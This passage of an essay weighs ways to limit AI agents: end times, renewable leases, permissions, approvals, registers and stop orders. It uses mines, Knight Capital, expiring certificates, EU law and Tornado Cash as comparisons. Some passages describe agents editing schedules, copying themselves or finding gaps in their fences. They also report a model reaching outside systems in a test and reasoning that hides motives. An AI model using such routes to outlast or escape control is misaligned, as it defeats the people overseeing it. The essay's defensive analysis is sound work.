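The simplest limit is a fixed end time, after which the agent stops unless a person restarts it. Zittrain suggests that an agent should stop after a certain number of steps, based on the "time to live" of data packets on the internet. Each packet carries a number that every router on its path reduces by one, and when the number reaches zero, the router discards the packet. Without this limit, a mistake in the network's settings could keep a packet circulating forever.

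The method works for packets because the routers do the counting. Something outside an agent also has to enforce its end time, since an agent that can edit its own schedule or start a copy of itself could keep running past that time. Cloud services commonly cut off computing jobs after a maximum time, mainly to control costs, but an agent that restarts every morning as a new job can continue indefinitely without reaching the limit.

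A renewable lease, like the one suggested for a networked mine, lets useful work continue for longer. For an agent, the lease could be an access token or a monthly budget that has to be renewed. Many cloud services already issue tokens that last only minutes or hours. The lease works only if the services the agent uses refuse expired tokens and the agent has no other way to get access, such as a permanent password saved in a file.

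As with the mine, the renewal must come from a person who has checked the situation. Zittrain calls a subscription a natural checkpoint because the customer must stay connected to the service and leaves a trail that investigators can follow. This is too optimistic about subscriptions that renew automatically, since people often keep paying for services they have forgotten. An automatic charge to a company card can keep an agent running when nobody is checking on it, just as a transmitter can keep a minefield switched on after the checkpoint has closed.

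Some of the best evidence on leases comes from the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A certificate expires on a set date, but its issuer can revoke it earlier, for example if someone steals the site's key. Revocation, a kind of stop order, has worked badly because many browsers accept a certificate when they can't check whether it has been revoked. Partly for this reason, browser makers and issuers have agreed to shorten certificates' lives. Since March 2026 a new public certificate may last at most 200 days, and from March 2029 the maximum will be 47. Most large sites renew automatically, so certificates are evidence that expiry can work on an enormous scale, but not that anyone checks whether a certificate should be renewed.

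### Permissions and approvals

An owner can also confine an agent to named tools and data, which does roughly what a fence does for a minefield. An agent that sorts invoices may need to read one mailbox and write to one spreadsheet, but it doesn't need to make payments. Software outside the agent has to enforce these limits. Someone also has to consider what the permitted tools can do together, because an agent that can send e-mail may persuade a colleague to make a payment it can't make itself.

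Such a fence has failed even at a leading developer. An unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test, and in August 2026 the company said it was tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Unlike a mine, which cannot work around its timer, an agent that is good at finding gaps in software may find one in its own fence.

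Another option is to let the agent work freely but require a person to approve consequential actions, such as paying money or deleting files. OpenAI's white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* recommended this, and many coding agents ask before they run a risky command. As with the Spider munition, the action doesn't happen unless a person approves it.

The main weakness of approvals is that people stop reading the requests. Zittrain jokes that users will grant any permission to see a hamster dance on their screen. Approval is also impossible when a system acts too often. Knight's software made nearly 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to approve one by one. But if the orders had stopped when the account passed $2 million, someone could have answered a single request to continue. Approval therefore works best for a few rare actions that the owner has chosen in advance.

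### Registers and stop orders

A register would link each agent to a person or company responsible for it. Alan Chan and colleagues argue in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that regulators need information about who uses agents and how, especially when people use them to do harm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds "rollbacks", which undo what an agent has done, and channels for reporting incidents. Rollbacks are useful because some mistakes, unlike an explosion, can be reversed. For example, a bank can reverse some mistaken payments.

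Zittrain compares an agent's label to a car's licence plate, which lets the authorities find the owner without telling every passer-by who is driving. To encourage labels, he suggests capping the liability of companies that label their agents. Businesses could also be suspicious of unlabelled agents, so a pizza shop might ask who is behind an order for a thousand pizzas.

In 2024 Zittrain said there was no inventory of where AI models were in use. The EU is setting up a database of high-risk AI systems, but it is meant to list products and the organisations responsible for them, not every running copy. A register of agents is useful only if the agents' labels are hard to forge and somebody updates the entry when the owner changes jobs or the company closes. Even then, people can use it only to find out where to look and whom to ask, as with an accurate minefield map.

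A stop order is more direct. If a central system could stop a program within 35 seconds of an order, and somebody had given that order immediately, Knight would have lost about $6 million at its average rate of loss, instead of $460 million. But somebody has to give the order, and Knight's staff watched the positions grow without disconnecting the system.

So a stop order depends on someone noticing the problem, having the authority to act and being willing to interrupt the work. Monitoring helps people notice problems, but it uses extra compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* also reports a warning from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. And a developer's central system can stop only the jobs that the developer runs, not an agent that uses a downloaded model on somebody else's computer.

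### When the owner disappears

The six limits differ most once nobody is looking after the agent.

| Limit | If the owner disappears |
|---|---|
| Fixed end time | The agent stops on schedule |
| Lease | The agent loses its access when the current lease runs out |
| Confined permissions | The agent keeps running within its permissions |
| Approval of consequential actions | Routine work continues, but consequential actions wait |
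| Register | The agent keeps running, and the entry names someone who has gone |
| Stop order | The agent keeps running until someone else can give the order |

An agent on a lease stops unless somebody sends a message to renew it, while an agent with only a stop order runs until somebody sends a message to end it. If the owner dies, goes bankrupt or loses interest, or if the connection between owner and agent breaks, no message arrives. The leased agent then stops and the other carries on. Like the battery in a self-deactivating mine, a lease fails safe because the safer result requires no action.

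If owners abandon their agents at random times, an agent on a 30-day lease runs for another 15 days on average. An agent with ten years of prepaid computing and only a stop button might run for most of those ten years.

But even a one-hour lease could have expired too late to stop a failure like Knight's. An agent that can do great damage within minutes also needs a limit tied to that damage, such as a $2 million cap that blocks further orders without waiting for a person.

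### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires that people be able to effectively oversee "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, for as long as the systems are in use. Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires organisations that use these systems to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence.

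Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. According to a recital of the AI Act, this should help them deal with risks from systems that continue to learn. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the duty lasts for the system's lifetime. These rules go well beyond Amended Protocol II, which lets an army bury a persistent anti-vehicle mine and never check it during the war. But the duty falls on the provider, which may go out of business while its agents are still running.

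The duties also begin late. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set new starting dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company's hiring agent released in early 2027 could therefore run for 20 years without these duties if its design did not change significantly. Many agents that write code or manage a calendar would not count as high-risk.

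A separate law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), deals with compensation. It applies to products, including software, placed on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

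Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The directive removes this defence for defective software and for missing safety updates, if these were within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a developer that can still update an agent may be liable for a danger that appears years after the sale. According to its recitals, the directive does not itself oblige anyone to supply updates.

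The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. Without such a modification, someone injured by an agent in its eleventh year on the market has no claim under the directive.

The directive also lets individuals claim only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. Knight could not have used it to recover its trading losses, and a person whose agent lost their savings on bad investments would probably have to rely on other laws.

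Making liability depend on control could encourage developers to give up control. A developer who can no longer send updates would be harder to hold liable for a danger that only a later update could have fixed. Developers would still be liable for defects present at the start, though, and a court might well find that an agent nobody can stop was defective from the beginning.

### Software that nobody can change

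Some developers have permanently given up control of their software. Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer, a service that pools many users' deposits and lets each user withdraw to a new address, which hides where the money came from. It runs on smart contracts, programs stored on the Ethereum network that act automatically when a user calls them. The developers put it online in 2019, and in 2020 they irreversibly removed their power to alter or delete the contracts that hold the pooled money, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

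The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022 because criminals, including hackers linked to North Korea, had used it to launder stolen funds. Six users sued, including Tyler Almeida, who had used the service to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers' attention.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for the Tornado Cash users. Willett (2024) wrote for the three judges in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the law lets the government block foreign property, and that software nobody can own or control is not property. Tornado Cash could not "unplug" these contracts the way the owner of a vending machine can unplug the machine. The contracts had also kept running despite the sanctions, and North Korean users could still withdraw their money.

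None of the six limits would help much here. The contracts have no end date, and there is no lease to cancel because users pay the network's fees each time they use one. There is no current owner to list in a register, and nobody could carry out a stop order. An AI agent would be harder to keep running this way, because a large model needs computing power that somebody has to supply and pay for. But Zittrain suggests that people could use a blockchain to endow a program with enough money to run for a long time, much as they endow the upkeep of a cemetery plot.

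With the software out of reach, prosecutors have pursued the people who wrote it. In 2025 a jury convicted one developer, Roman Storm, on a money-transmitting charge but reached no verdict on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that his motion for acquittal is still pending.

The ruling in Van Loon also gives developers a reason to make their software unalterable. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who keep the ability to upgrade their contracts may expose those contracts to sanctions, while some legislation requires that ability. Marta Bo's concern about armies choosing weapons that nobody can stop therefore applies to software too. One answer would be to judge the decision to give up control, as with a commander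 who withdraws and leaves his mines armed. Tornado Cash's developers gave up control at the ceremony in 2020. They had a legitimate reason, since users no longer had to trust them with their money, but it also left them unable to stop criminals.

### Where the comparison with mines fails

A mine that stops working rarely harms anyone except the army that relied on it, but most agents do useful work, so stopping them can hurt people. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for much of a day for millions of people, including customers of the British operator O2. An agent that orders medicine for a clinic should not stop without warning just because its manager is on holiday.

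The owner can reduce this danger by naming several people who may renew the lease and having the system warn them well before it lapses. The agent could also lose its powers in stages. For example, it might first be barred from taking on new tasks but have a few days to finish or hand over existing ones. The right length for a lease depends on whether it would be worse for the agent to run too long or stop too soon. A short lease suits an agent that trades shares, while an agent that keeps a hospital's freezers cold may need a long one and a person on call.

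Software is also much easier to copy than a mine. A stop order that reaches 999 copies of an agent and misses one leaves the owner with the same problem Knight had with its eighth server. A lease can handle this better, because every copy needs a valid token and the bank or cloud service can refuse them all, including copies the owner has forgotten. But a copy that someone runs on their own computer with a downloaded model doesn't need a token to keep going. The lease would keep that copy out of the owner's accounts but wouldn't stop it from running.

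Finally, an agent's owner can change it remotely after it starts work. A developer can fix thousands of copies overnight, which no army can do with buried pressure mines. But an update can also invalidate an earlier safety check, and the trouble at Knight began with an update. An update should therefore end the existing lease, so that somebody has to check the new version before it can act. The SEC found that a second person reviewing Knight's installation could have spotted the missed server and prevented the incident.
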